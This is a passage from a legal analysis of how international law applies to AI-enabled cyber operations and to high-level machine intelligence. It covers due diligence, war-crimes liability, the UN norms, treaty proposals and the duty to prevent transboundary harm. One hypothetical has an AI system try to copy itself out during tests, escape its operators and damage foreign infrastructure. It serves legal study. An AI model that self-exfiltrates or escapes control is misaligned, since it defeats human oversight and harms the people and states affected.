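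The legal argument against this duty is not very strong. In Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice stated a general principle and did not limit it to mines or the sea, and UN members have agreed that the voluntary norms do not replace existing obligations. But the doubters include governments that host much of the world's computing, and the duty is less effective if the states best placed to carry it out reject it.

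If the duty applies, it could bind a state that hosts an AI developer or a data centre. In the rented-model case, suppose the company tells State C's government that hackers are using its servers against State B's power stations. State C now knows about a specific operation on its territory and can probably stop it by ordering the company to close an account, so it would struggle to justify doing nothing.

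The argument is weaker if State C knows only that people sometimes misuse AI models. The Tallinn Manual's experts accepted a duty of due diligence, but did not think it required states to take general preventive measures. Coco and Dias go further, arguing that states must take due care in the design, development and deployment of AI, and proposing measures such as impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and regulation. Such measures would help with downloadable models, because the developer's state can do much more before publication than afterwards. But they go well beyond warning approaching ships of a known minefield, which Albania failed to do. The duty to prevent environmental harm across borders might be a better basis for them, because it applies to risky activities before anything has gone wrong.

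A duty that depends on knowledge may also discourage governments from finding out about misuse. Albania lost partly because it kept a close watch on its waters. A government that requires AI companies to report misuse will learn of more operations that it then has to stop, while one that asks for no reports can say it did not know. Coco and Dias's "should know" standard reduces this problem, but courts would still have to decide how much a government should have known about a private company's customers.

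Even if State B proves a breach, it may not receive compensation. Serbia violated its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, but the court awarded no compensation because it was not sufficiently certain that action by Serbia would have prevented the killings. Albania was liable for all the damage to the British ships, although someone else may have laid the mines. If State C could have stopped the agent by closing one account, its position is closer to Albania's.

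### When an individual is guilty of a war crime

A state can be responsible without any person being guilty of a crime. The International Court of Justice held in the Bosnian case that a state may be responsible for genocide even if no court has convicted an individual.

Individual guilt usually depends on a person's state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. A person meets this standard for a harmful result if they want to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

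Suppose an officer launches an agent against an army base during a war, and the agent also shuts down a hospital, killing patients. The officer may be guilty if the hospital was the real target. An officer who knew only of some risk to hospitals would probably not meet the standard in Article 30 of the Rome Statute, because ICC judges have held that awareness of a mere risk is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as sufficient for unlawful attacks on civilians.

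An officer who launches an agent built on an opaque model is harder to prosecute, because the officer can truthfully say that nobody knew what it would do. That defense is weaker if the officer launches the same agent after it has shut down three hospitals, because the officer then has a good idea that it will shut down another.

The officer's superiors would also be hard to convict. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty if they should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to act, but this requires that someone under their command committed a crime, and an AI agent cannot commit one. Engineers are even harder to convict, since people who help with a crime are generally guilty only if they meant to facilitate it.

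The ICC prosecutor's office issued a policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, the policy affirms that the Rome Statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace. In its *Position Paper* on an earlier draft, a working group of the ICC Bar Association welcomed the inclusion of AI-facilitated conduct and recommended some improvements. A policy can clarify how prosecutors read Article 30 of the Statute, but it cannot lower the standard of intent the treaty sets.

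### Whether a tool leaves a gap

Those who see no gap reply that an AI agent is a tool, and that people remain responsible for how they use it. Lewis supports this view by arguing that existing international law presupposes human beings as its legal agents. He infers that people must be able to administer and understand any AI they use in armed conflict, and to attribute its use to someone. Marques likewise concludes that AI creates no legal vacuum.

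An AI agent chooses its own methods, so it is arguably more like a soldier than a rifle. This makes little difference to a state's responsibility for an agent that belongs to one of its military units, because a state is also responsible for soldiers who disobey orders. Treating the agent as an independent actor would be worse for victims than treating it as a tool, because State A could then claim that the agent had acted alone.

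It also works fairly well for the stopped cranes in State D. State A is still responsible for launching the agent, and any gap comes from rules that require intent or from uncertainty about what was foreseeable. A stray missile could raise the same questions, although an agent that plans its own route will probably raise them more often.

The reply is less helpful when the user of the tool does not work for a state. The hackers with the rented model and the person with the downloaded one are both answerable for their actions, but State B cannot hold a government responsible unless it proves control, instructions or a failure of due diligence. The same was true before hackers used AI, but AI reduces the number of people an operation needs. A large team has to recruit, pay and coordinate its members, and each of these activities can leave evidence of a state's involvement. One person with a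 capable agent may need only a target from a government, and an intelligence officer can pass that on in a single conversation.

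## Proposals for new rules on AI-enabled cyber operations

States that want clearer limits on AI-enabled cyber operations can agree on what existing law means, build on eleven non-binding norms from 2015, or negotiate a treaty. Governments were arguing over these options well before capable AI agents existed, so most of the resulting texts do not mention AI.

### Agreeing on what existing law means

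States can settle what a treaty means without amending it. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. If all the parties to Additional Protocol I agreed that disabling a computer system is an attack, military lawyers would have to take that into account, and parliaments would not need to ratify the agreement.

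The UN General Assembly did something similar for aggression. In 1974, after more than twenty years of argument, it adopted by consensus a definition that includes sending armed bands to carry out grave attacks on another state. The definition was not binding, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice treated the part about armed bands as customary law.

Cyber operations have no equivalent text yet. The closest are the 2024 Red Cross and Red Crescent resolution, the Global Initiative's document on cyber operations and the 37 published national positions. The EU, Japan and Australia favour this route. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that most delegations at the Global Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026 supported strengthening the existing framework. They widely agreed that much work on international law remained,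 but not on how to do it.

An agreement that essential civilian data is an object would settle the earlier case of the deleted hospital list against State A. But interpretation has to start from words that states have already accepted. Lawyers could perhaps read the duty to take feasible precautions as requiring an off switch, but they would struggle to find in any existing treaty a duty to keep a record of an agent's commands, or to warn other states that the agent has got out of control.

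### The eleven norms of 2015

Experts from twenty countries negotiated the eleven norms, and the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by them. Another group of experts added guidance on each norm in 2021 (Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). The norms do not mention AI agents, but the right-hand column below shows how each might apply to them.

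| Norm | What states should do | Possible application to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and prevent harmful practices | Agree on limits for agents |
| B | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including its context | Ask whether an agent malfunctioned before accusing its owner of an attack |
| C | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts | Act when an AI company reports that state-backed hackers are using its servers |
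| D | Share information and help prosecute criminal and terrorist use | Pass on account records and logs |
| E | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression | Restrain the use of AI to sort stolen personal data |
| F | Not damage or impair critical infrastructure contrary to international law | Keep agents out of power grids and water systems |
| G | Protect their own critical infrastructure | Secure the AI systems that help to run it |
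| H | Answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack | Stop an agent that is running on their territory |
| I | Protect supply chains and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools | Restrict sales of agents built for intrusion |
| J | Encourage responsible reporting of software flaws | Tell software makers about flaws that AI finds |
| K | Not harm other states' computer emergency response teams or misuse their own | Bar agents from those teams' systems |

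Norm F is the most important of these for a victim. It applies in peacetime and covers activity that "otherwise impairs the use and operation" of critical infrastructure, so it doesn't require physical damage. If State A switched off State B's power station for an evening, State B could invoke the norm without showing that this was an attack. But the norm covers only activity that is already contrary to the state's obligations under international law, so its application depends on the disputes over sovereignty and coercion. It also refers to intentional damage, so State A could say that its agent had wrecked the turbines by mistake.

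Most of the states that discussed the norms in 2023, including Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States, thought them sufficient and wanted to focus on implementing them. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua doubted that voluntary norms could be effective. Cuba and Iran also complained that too few states had helped to write them. Brazil, Egypt and Singapore were among the states that saw no need to choose between implementing the existing norms and writing new ones.

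A few proposals dealt with AI directly. In March 2024 South Africa suggested a norm to "protect against AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems", and in December Bangladesh proposed that states ensure that AI built into computer systems on their territory is transparent, accountable and unbiased. Neither proposal won consensus. South Africa's wording is so short that it is hard to tell which operations it would rule out.

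Part of the resistance was to discussing AI in this forum at all. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, the EU and several developing countries wanted to prioritise emerging AI threats, while the United States and Israel considered detailed discussion of them outside the group's mandate. The article argues that states can deal with AI under existing frameworks, as long as these focus on behaviour and intent, but UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* finds that the governance of AI in cyber security does not clearly fit the UN's framework for responsible state behaviour.

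The first view works well for norm F, which concerns what happens to infrastructure, but less well for an agent's design. None of the eleven norms covers how much an agent may decide for itself or what tests it should pass before anyone releases it into a foreign network.

This limitation also affects attempts to apply the norms to military AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study published in September, looks for lessons in the cyber talks that could help future talks on military AI, and highlights convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Some norms would carry over fairly easily. Norm B's advice to consider the context of an incident could help a government decide whether a drone crossed its border on orders or because its software failed. Norm I could discourage states from passing military AI to groups that cannot control it. But the cyber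 norms mostly concern how states treat each other, while much of the debate on military AI is about what a state does inside its own armed forces, such as testing and training, and diplomats would have to write new norms for that.

The eleven norms are not binding, and better wording would not change that. At a webinar summarised by Digital Watch, the Indian diplomat Asoke Mukerji proposed that states review the norms and perhaps make them binding one sector at a time. States built much of their law against terrorism this way, with separate treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and bombings. A treaty limited to, say, attacks on hospitals' computers would be easier to agree on than a treaty about cyberspace as a whole, but it would not cover most operations.

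### Russia's draft concept for a convention

In May 2023 Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria submitted a concept for a UN convention on international information security. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press-release on the Concept of the UN Convention on International Information Security* (2023) presented it as a prototype and said that support for a universal binding treaty was growing. Kastelic lists Cuba and Venezuela as co-sponsors of a December 2024 version. Pakistan and Iran have also supported a binding instrument. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for binding agreements again at the Global Mechanism in July 2026.

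The Russian Federation's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations* does not mention AI, but several of its principles would affect AI-enabled operations. States could not use force against another state's information infrastructure or use technology to undermine its sovereignty. They would have to set up mechanisms to prevent computer attacks from their territory and help to trace the source. The concept also repeats most of norm F, but the unofficial English translation lists a breach of international law and damage to critical infrastructure as alternatives, so either alone might violate the rule.

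If State A and State B both joined such a convention, State A would probably break it by switching off the power station, even if it damaged nothing. State B would still have to prove who did it. Under Russia's concept, states could not blame another state solely because an operation came from its territory, and they would have to substantiate their accusations. Existing law on state responsibility is fairly similar. But Russia's text would also bar states from using unsubstantiated accusations to impose sanctions, and it does not specify who would judge whether an accusation was substantiated. It leaves the details of verification to later negotiations.

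The concept is weaker on the AI tools themselves. It lists the publication of free tools for computer attacks as a threat, and such tools might include a downloadable model adapted for hacking, but it contains no corresponding duty.

Western critics object mainly to what the concept would let governments do at home. It lists information that harms the "spiritual, moral and cultural environment of States" as a threat, alongside attacks on critical infrastructure, and recognises each state's sovereign right to manage its "information and cultural space" under its own laws. A government could cite these clauses to justify closing an opposition newspaper's website as a matter of international security. Just Security connects Russia's treaty diplomacy with its domestic doctrines of 2000 and 2016, which aimed to shield Russians from "harmful" information. DGAP's *The Dangers of a New Russian Proposal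 for a UN Convention* (2023) favours an alternative with a freer approach to internet governance.

The concept includes respect for free expression. It allows restrictions that follow national legislation and protect security, public order, health or morals, and it cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But the Covenant also requires any such restriction to be necessary, and the concept omits that condition. The critics are right to worry about this, because the necessity requirement lets a court strike down a restriction that a parliament has properly passed.

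This is a strong argument against Russia's text, but a treaty could protect power stations without regulating the press. Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States object more broadly that the real problem is states ignoring existing rules. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* concludes that this split has simply carried over into the Global Mechanism.

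### The call for a Digital Geneva Convention

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the best-known proposal for a different kind of treaty, a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime, as the Geneva Conventions protect them in war. Governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure. They would report software flaws to the software's makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them, and any cyber weapons they built would be limited, precise and not reusable. Smith also wanted an independent organisation to investigate attacks and publish evidence of which states were responsible.

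Three months later, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. It used a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, which lent support to Smith's point about stockpiling. But governments did not take up the proposal. It would have deprived intelligence services of some of their most useful methods, and technology companies would have been among those who benefited most.

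AI makes Smith's ideas more attractive but harder to apply. If AI lets governments find flaws much faster, a duty to report them would protect many more people. The requirement that weapons not be reusable suits a program written for one target, as Stuxnet was, but works poorly for a general-purpose agent, whose owner can give it a new target in one sentence.

### Limits on targets, spread and autonomy

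In July 2026, the ICRC asked states whether "increasingly autonomous ICT capabilities" need additional limits in armed conflict, but it did not propose any specific limits on autonomy. It has recommended specific limits on autonomous weapons since 2021. It would ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and restrict the targets, duration and area of the rest. States could use similar categories for cyber agents, in peacetime as well as in war.

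Governments have said most about which targets to protect. In the UN talks from 2021 to 2025, states including Switzerland, Israel and Ireland stressed the health sector. India, the Netherlands and Canada pointed to the technical core of the internet, and others added elections and civil aviation. The ICRC wants states to reaffirm the protection of hospitals and relief organisations. In 2022, intruders accessed its data on missing people, detainees and separated children.

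A list of forbidden targets suits an AI agent fairly well, because its developers can tell it never to touch a hospital's systems, which is much simpler than teaching it to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The agent still has to recognise a hospital's data when it is stored on the same rented server as an army's. The ICRC suggests that states separate military from civilian infrastructure where feasible, which would also help the agent tell the two apart.

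Fewer proposals deal with tools that spread by themselves. Smith's demand for limited and precise weapons would rule out most such tools. In 2019, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a panel of former officials and other specialists, proposed that no one, including states, should take over the public's devices to form botnets, which are networks of machines under an intruder's control. An agent that copied itself onto strangers' computers to get more computing power would arguably break that rule, even if it did no other damage.

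Other proposals would restrict offensive cyber tools. Russia proposed in 2022 that states give up creating technology specifically designed to harm other countries' infrastructure, and in March 2023 China called on all countries to commit to the non-proliferation of offensive cyber technology. Britain, France, Canada and Switzerland proposed narrower national measures against the spread of commercial hacking tools, drawing on the Pall Mall Process, an initiative on such tools that Britain and France launched in 2024. The narrower measures are more practical. General-purpose models would fall outside Russia's wording because nobody designs them specifically to cause harm, and a ban wide enough to include them would also deny them to defenders.

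Human approval of AI agents' actions has received little attention. Kastelic's non-exhaustive list of proposed norms includes none that would require a person to approve an agent's actions. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* warns that the wish to act "at the speed of cyberspace" risks removing people from decisions, but it proposes no rule.

Any such rule would have to specify what the person approves. If an officer had to confirm every command, the agent would lose most of its speed, and the officer would probably start confirming without reading. A single approval at launch would give the officer little control if the agent then chose its own targets. A compromise would be to require approval of the target and the intended effect, and new approval before the agent entered a network in another country. This could have saved State D's port in the earlier example,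 provided the agent could tell which country the network was in.

### What the UN Cybercrime Convention shows about negotiating

States recently completed one binding UN treaty on computers, and its history gives some idea of what they might accept. Russia began the process. PISM's *Online Warfare* explains that Russia wanted to move cooperation to the UN because it had not ratified the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention and would not accept foreign services operating on its territory. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting the treaty. The United States and the EU's members voted against.

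Russia wanted the UN cybercrime convention to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, the final text covers hacking and fraud. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. Parties must criminalise unauthorised access to computer systems, interception of data, interference with data or systems, and computer-related forgery and fraud. The convention also covers child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

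These offences apply whether or not the offender uses AI. The convention also requires parties to criminalise making or supplying a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, if the supplier intends it to be used to commit them. Someone who turned a downloaded model into a hacking agent and sold it to criminals would probably be guilty, but the developer of the original model would not.

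The convention deals with crimes by individuals and companies, so no article prohibits a government from carrying out a cyber operation itself. Each party promises to punish certain acts under its own law when someone commits them intentionally and "without right". Officers in State A's cyber command act on government orders, so State A will regard them as having that right. State B could charge them under its own law, but State A would be very unlikely to hand them over.

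*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the convention by early December 2026, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of EU members, but not the United States. Only three countries had ratified it, and it needs forty ratifications to take effect. Russia planned to submit it to parliament, with reservations, by the end of the year.

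The convention weakens the argument that negotiating with Russia must end in a treaty that supports censorship. Western governments opposed the talks but joined them anyway, and they kept offences based on opinion out of the text. They did not get everything they wanted. Parties can request electronic evidence about any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, and critics fear that repressive governments will use this power against dissidents. Cybercrime was also an easier subject than limits on cyber operations, because every government wants help catching fraudsters and none had to give up its own operations.

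Russia now hopes to add a protocol to the cybercrime convention. In August 2026, its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the protocol was necessary to stop terrorists from using new technology, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Постпред РФ при ООН призвал принять протокол к Конвенции по киберпреступности*, 2026). In November, Antipov's *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН* (2026) reported that Russia had proposed international liability for the criminal use of AI.

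Governments will meet in January 2027, but accounts of the meeting's purpose differ. РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026) reports a Russian foreign ministry official as saying that negotiations on the protocol to the Convention against Cybercrime would begin then in Vienna. Propp says the meeting is to consider whether to negotiate a protocol, and sees it as another opening for Russia's "information control agenda".

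A clause on AI might add little for ordinary hacking, which the convention already covers whatever tool the hacker uses. It could matter more when someone's AI agent commits a crime that the person never intended, because the present offences require intent. The convention must have sixty parties before they can consider adopting a protocol.

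## How far general international law reaches high-level machine intelligence

No treaty requires a government to control the training of high-level machine intelligence, but general international law may already do so. The best argument that it does starts with a case about air pollution. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and timber in the American state of Washington. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let anyone use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It held Canada responsible although a private company ran the smelter, and it set rules for operating the plant in future.

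### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) set out a procedure for meeting this duty. They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm to other states, including a low probability of disastrous harm. Such an activity needs the government's prior authorisation. Before deciding, the government must assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their reply. If consultations fail, it may still authorise the activity, but it must take the other states' interests into account.

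Under these rules, a government would have to require a licence for training any system that might escape human control, and warn its neighbours. It would not be exempt from either duty merely because it thought an escape unlikely.

The articles have serious limits, however. States have not turned them into a treaty, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no instrument based on them. The articles also let a government withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which could cover nearly everything important about an advanced model.

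The articles also apply only to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, so they would probably cover an AI system that wrecked foreign power stations. The commission deliberately left out harm from economic policies, so the articles would not cover a system that did office work so cheaply that millions of people abroad lost their jobs. Such job losses may be the most predictable way for high-level machine intelligence to hurt other countries. Coco and Dias argue that the customary duty is wider than the articles, since it has roots in older disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, but even that duty would have to be extended a long way to protect foreign workers from competition.

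### What the climate opinion adds

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the UN General Assembly's request. It held that the duty to prevent harm applies to global environmental problems to which many states contribute, and rejected some states' argument that the duty covers only direct damage from one country to another, as in the Trail Smelter arbitration.

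Much of the court's reasoning would support applying the duty to AI. The duty begins when there is a risk of significant harm, even if none has yet occurred. The required care increases with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm, so a grave enough danger calls for precautions even if it is unlikely. States with more money and expertise must do more, and most leading AI developers are in such states.

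The court also said that states must "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to assess a risk. The Corfu Channel duty can reward a government for not investigating, and this requirement removes much of that reward. A government that fails to regulate a private company is responsible for that failure, so a victim does not have to show that the government controlled the company.

But the court was considering greenhouse gases, and it described the duty as one to prevent environmental harm. Its reasoning could still extend to AI, because it traced the duty partly to Corfu Channel, a case that did not involve pollution. An article in Just Security concludes that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory.

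The evidence is a harder problem. The court set a strict standard of care for climate change because scientists had established the risk beyond dispute, and it relied on decades of reports from the UN's climate panel. Nobody has established the danger of high-level machine intelligence in this way. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might eventually provide some of the evidence, though only on civilian systems. For now, a court that accepted the analogy would probably require governments to assess and supervise the most advanced training, but would be much less likely to require them to stop it.

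### Whether precaution can make up for missing evidence

Under the precautionary principle, as states agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law that applies well beyond the environment. They conclude that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is.

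Treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety partly support their argument about precaution. But a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The International Court of Justice's climate opinion, which came out after their article, also gives the argument only partial support. The Court called precaution a guiding principle and made it part of due diligence, so a state fails in its duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". Because this ties precaution to the duty to prevent harm, precaution may not apply to AI if that duty does not.

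If the duty does apply to AI, plausible indications of risk are not hard to find. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Researchers' opinions are much weaker evidence than measurements of carbon dioxide, but probably enough to oblige a government to investigate.

It is less clear what else a government must do. On the strictest reading of precaution, a developer has to prove that a system is safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues find this rule logical for AI but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof. Requiring such proof for high-level machine intelligence could amount to a ban, since nobody yet knows how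 to provide it. On the weakest reading, precaution only allows states to restrict AI, which would help a government defend its restrictions in a trade dispute but would not force a reluctant government to act.

Critics also object that precaution could delay or prevent AI's benefits. The American law professor John McGinnis argues that these benefits are certain while there is no consensus that AI poses an existential risk, so regulators should wait until they know more. Cass Sunstein, also an American law professor, has criticised strong versions of precaution because inaction carries risks too. A rule that delayed a medical AI system, for example, could lead to deaths. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself accepts a large margin of safety where a danger may be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. This is a good defence of narrow precautions, such as containment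 tests for the few most powerful systems, but a weaker defence of broad restrictions, which would mostly burden systems that could not cause a catastrophe.

### The right to life

Human rights law can apply to AI whether or not AI is an environmental problem. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, and governments must also protect people from dangers that private companies create. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, said that this duty extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can breach it even if nobody dies.

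The European Court of Human Rights has explained what such a duty involves. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger about two years earlier. In the resulting case, the court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing, operation, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to AI. This is perhaps the strongest part of their argument, because the court's rule depends on how dangerous an activity is and covers both public and private operators.

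The officials in Istanbul, however, knew of a specific danger at a specific place. Druzin and colleagues also cite a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders to show that a threat need not be imminent. The islanders feared that rising seas would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. But in 2022 the Human Rights Committee, while finding breaches of other rights, found no breach of their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from an AI system that no one has built yet.

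The Covenant also protects people within a state's territory and jurisdiction, which makes it harder for people abroad to use. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that a state can be responsible for environmental damage abroad that originates on its territory. In 2024, however, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate claim by six young people in Portugal against 32 other states, because the six were not within those states' jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice declined in its climate opinion to specify when a state's human rights duties extend abroad. A government's own residents therefore have the clearest claim against it over dangerous AI.

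### A system that escapes its operators

Suppose a company in State A is training a system that can do most human work. In March, the company's tests show the system trying to copy itself to outside computers. The company tells the technology ministry, which has no legal power to stop the training and does not ask parliament for any. In June, the system escapes its operators' control and spreads to rented servers in several countries. It disrupts payments in State B and damages power stations in State C.

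It is not obvious when State A first broke the law. Coco and Dias (2021) argued that a state breaches the Corfu Channel duty only once an act contrary to another state's rights has occurred, and breaches the duty to prevent significant harm only once the harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it. On this view, State A would have done nothing unlawful before June.

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not", and that failing to regulate or to assess a risk can be wrongful. If the same is true of AI, State A was probably in breach earlier, soon after the ministry received the test results and did nothing. It may have been in breach even before that, because it let the company train such a system without any law on licensing or risk assessment. The date matters because,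 if the breach occurred in March, other states would have been entitled to demand that the training stop while stopping it could still help.

State A only had to foresee a risk of significant harm, not how the system would escape or which countries it would damage. That risk was easy to foresee after the March tests. Before the tests, whether it should have foreseen the risk depends on what researchers generally knew about such systems, because states have to keep up with scientific and technical developments.

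If State A had licensed the company, required thorough tests and inspected the containment, and the system had still escaped by a method nobody knew about, State A might owe nothing, because the duty requires only reasonable care. States have accepted a stricter rule for space objects, but no similar convention exists for AI. Under a 1972 convention, the launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody proves it was at fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canadian territory in 1978.

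### Who could sue, and for what

State B and State C could claim reparation as injured states. Other states might also be able to demand that State A end its breach. The International Court of Justice held that any state can make this demand when another breaches its duty to protect the climate, because all states share an interest in that protection. The same right would arguably apply if a system threatened every country, but the court based its reasoning on shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas.

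Finding a court would be harder. States can consent in advance to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that currently does so, with exceptions. If State A were the United States or China, State B probably could not sue it there. The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion without State A's consent, but the opinion would not be binding, and the one on climate change took from March 2023 to July 2025.

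Victims could complain to the Human Rights Committee only if State A had accepted its procedure for individual complaints. The United States has ratified the Covenant but has not accepted this procedure, and China has not ratified the Covenant. Victims could also sue the company in State A's courts, where their chances would depend on national law.

Even a successful claim might achieve little. A court could order State A to end its breach, but State A might be unable to shut down a system that had copied itself to other countries. To get compensation, State C would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between State A's failure and the damage. State A would reply that better regulation would not have prevented the escape. Serbia did not have to pay compensation over Srebrenica because of a similar uncertainty, though the March warning puts State A in a weaker position.

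*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that work on responsible AI has focused much more on preventing harm than on liability and compensation afterwards, particularly for harm that crosses borders. One model to build on is the set of principles the International Law Commission adopted in 2006, under which the operator of a hazardous activity should pay compensation without proof of fault and carry insurance. The principles are not binding, and they have the same scope as the 2001 articles, so they also exclude non-physical harm.

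*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a proposal from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove negligence. But Tsalidis warns that a single failure could do more damage than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster ten times larger than one that would bankrupt it.

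### Harm that nobody can undo

The Trail tribunal could wait for evidence because the smelter's owners could reduce its emissions and farmers could plant again. In many fields, courts improve safety by examining accidents and making the next one less likely. This does not work if the first accident does permanent harm. If an AI system killed most people, or took control of governments and could not be removed, there might be no court to hear a claim and nobody able to pay compensation.

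Duties that apply before the harm therefore matter most, but they are the hardest to enforce. Before an accident, experts disagree about the danger, and the government can say that its precautions are reasonable. Foreign governments may not know that the company's tests went badly.

The International Court of Justice can order urgent provisional measures before it has all the evidence, sometimes within weeks, if it appears to have jurisdiction and a state's rights are at risk of irreparable damage. State B could have asked the court in April to order a halt to the training, but only if State A had accepted the court's jurisdiction and State B had somehow learned of the tests.

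In 1995, the International Court of Justice dismissed New Zealand's request to reopen its case against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. He argued that where damage may be irreversible, the state accused of threatening it should have to show that its activity is safe, because it holds most of the relevant information. His argument suits AI development well, since the developer has the test results and outsiders usually do not.

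### What lawyers have written about catastrophic risk

In 2013 Grant Wilson concluded that existing international law did not deal adequately with catastrophic risks from AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology, and favoured a treaty. The climate opinion has since strengthened the case for a duty to prevent such risks, but it has not given anyone the power to inspect a developer or stop a training run, so Wilson's conclusion about existing law still seems right.

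Afsah takes the contrary view that existing frameworks can accommodate most such risks. This is right about the escaped system in one sense, because a lawyer can say which principles are relevant to it. But those principles are much less helpful to an official who has to decide in March whether to halt the training.

The German international lawyer Silja Vöneky uses human rights as a standard for legitimate governance of existential and global catastrophic risks. Human rights can require a government to protect people from dangerous technology, but they also limit how it may do so. Searching every researcher's computer, for example, might make an AI system less likely to escape, but it would violate the right to privacy.

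Reinmar Nindler's 2019 article examines how well the United Nations could manage existential risks, with a focus on AI. Druzin and colleagues cite it to support a further duty to investigate and prosecute those responsible for an AI system that attacks people without wiping out humanity. Such prosecutions would come after the harm. The Security Council is the most powerful UN body for issuing a binding order beforehand.

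### What the Security Council could order

Article 25 of the UN Charter commits all UN members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council can impose binding measures once it determines a threat to the peace exists. It normally does so in response to a particular crisis, but in resolution 1540 of April 2004 it made general rules for every state, with no end date. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such efforts, and keep control of the relevant materials. These duties took effect without any state having to ratify them.

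A UN Security Council resolution on AI could require every state to license the most advanced training, require containment tests and report any escape at once. It would cover countries that might never join a treaty, so a developer could not avoid the rules by moving abroad. The Council would first have to determine that AI posed a threat to the peace, but it has wide discretion, and in 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat.

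The precedent has weaknesses. In 2004, India and other states questioned whether a council of fifteen should legislate for the world. Most states had already accepted treaties against the weapons in question, so the resolution extended familiar rules. States have no such treaties on advanced AI. They report on their own compliance with the resolution to a committee that cannot punish them. The resolution also dealt with terrorists and smugglers, and did not restrict the permanent members' own nuclear arsenals.

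A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are both permanent members. If both governments wanted limits on high-level machine intelligence, the Council could extend those limits to the rest of the world within days, but it could not impose them on either government over that government's objection.

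## Proposals for a treaty or agency on high-level machine intelligence

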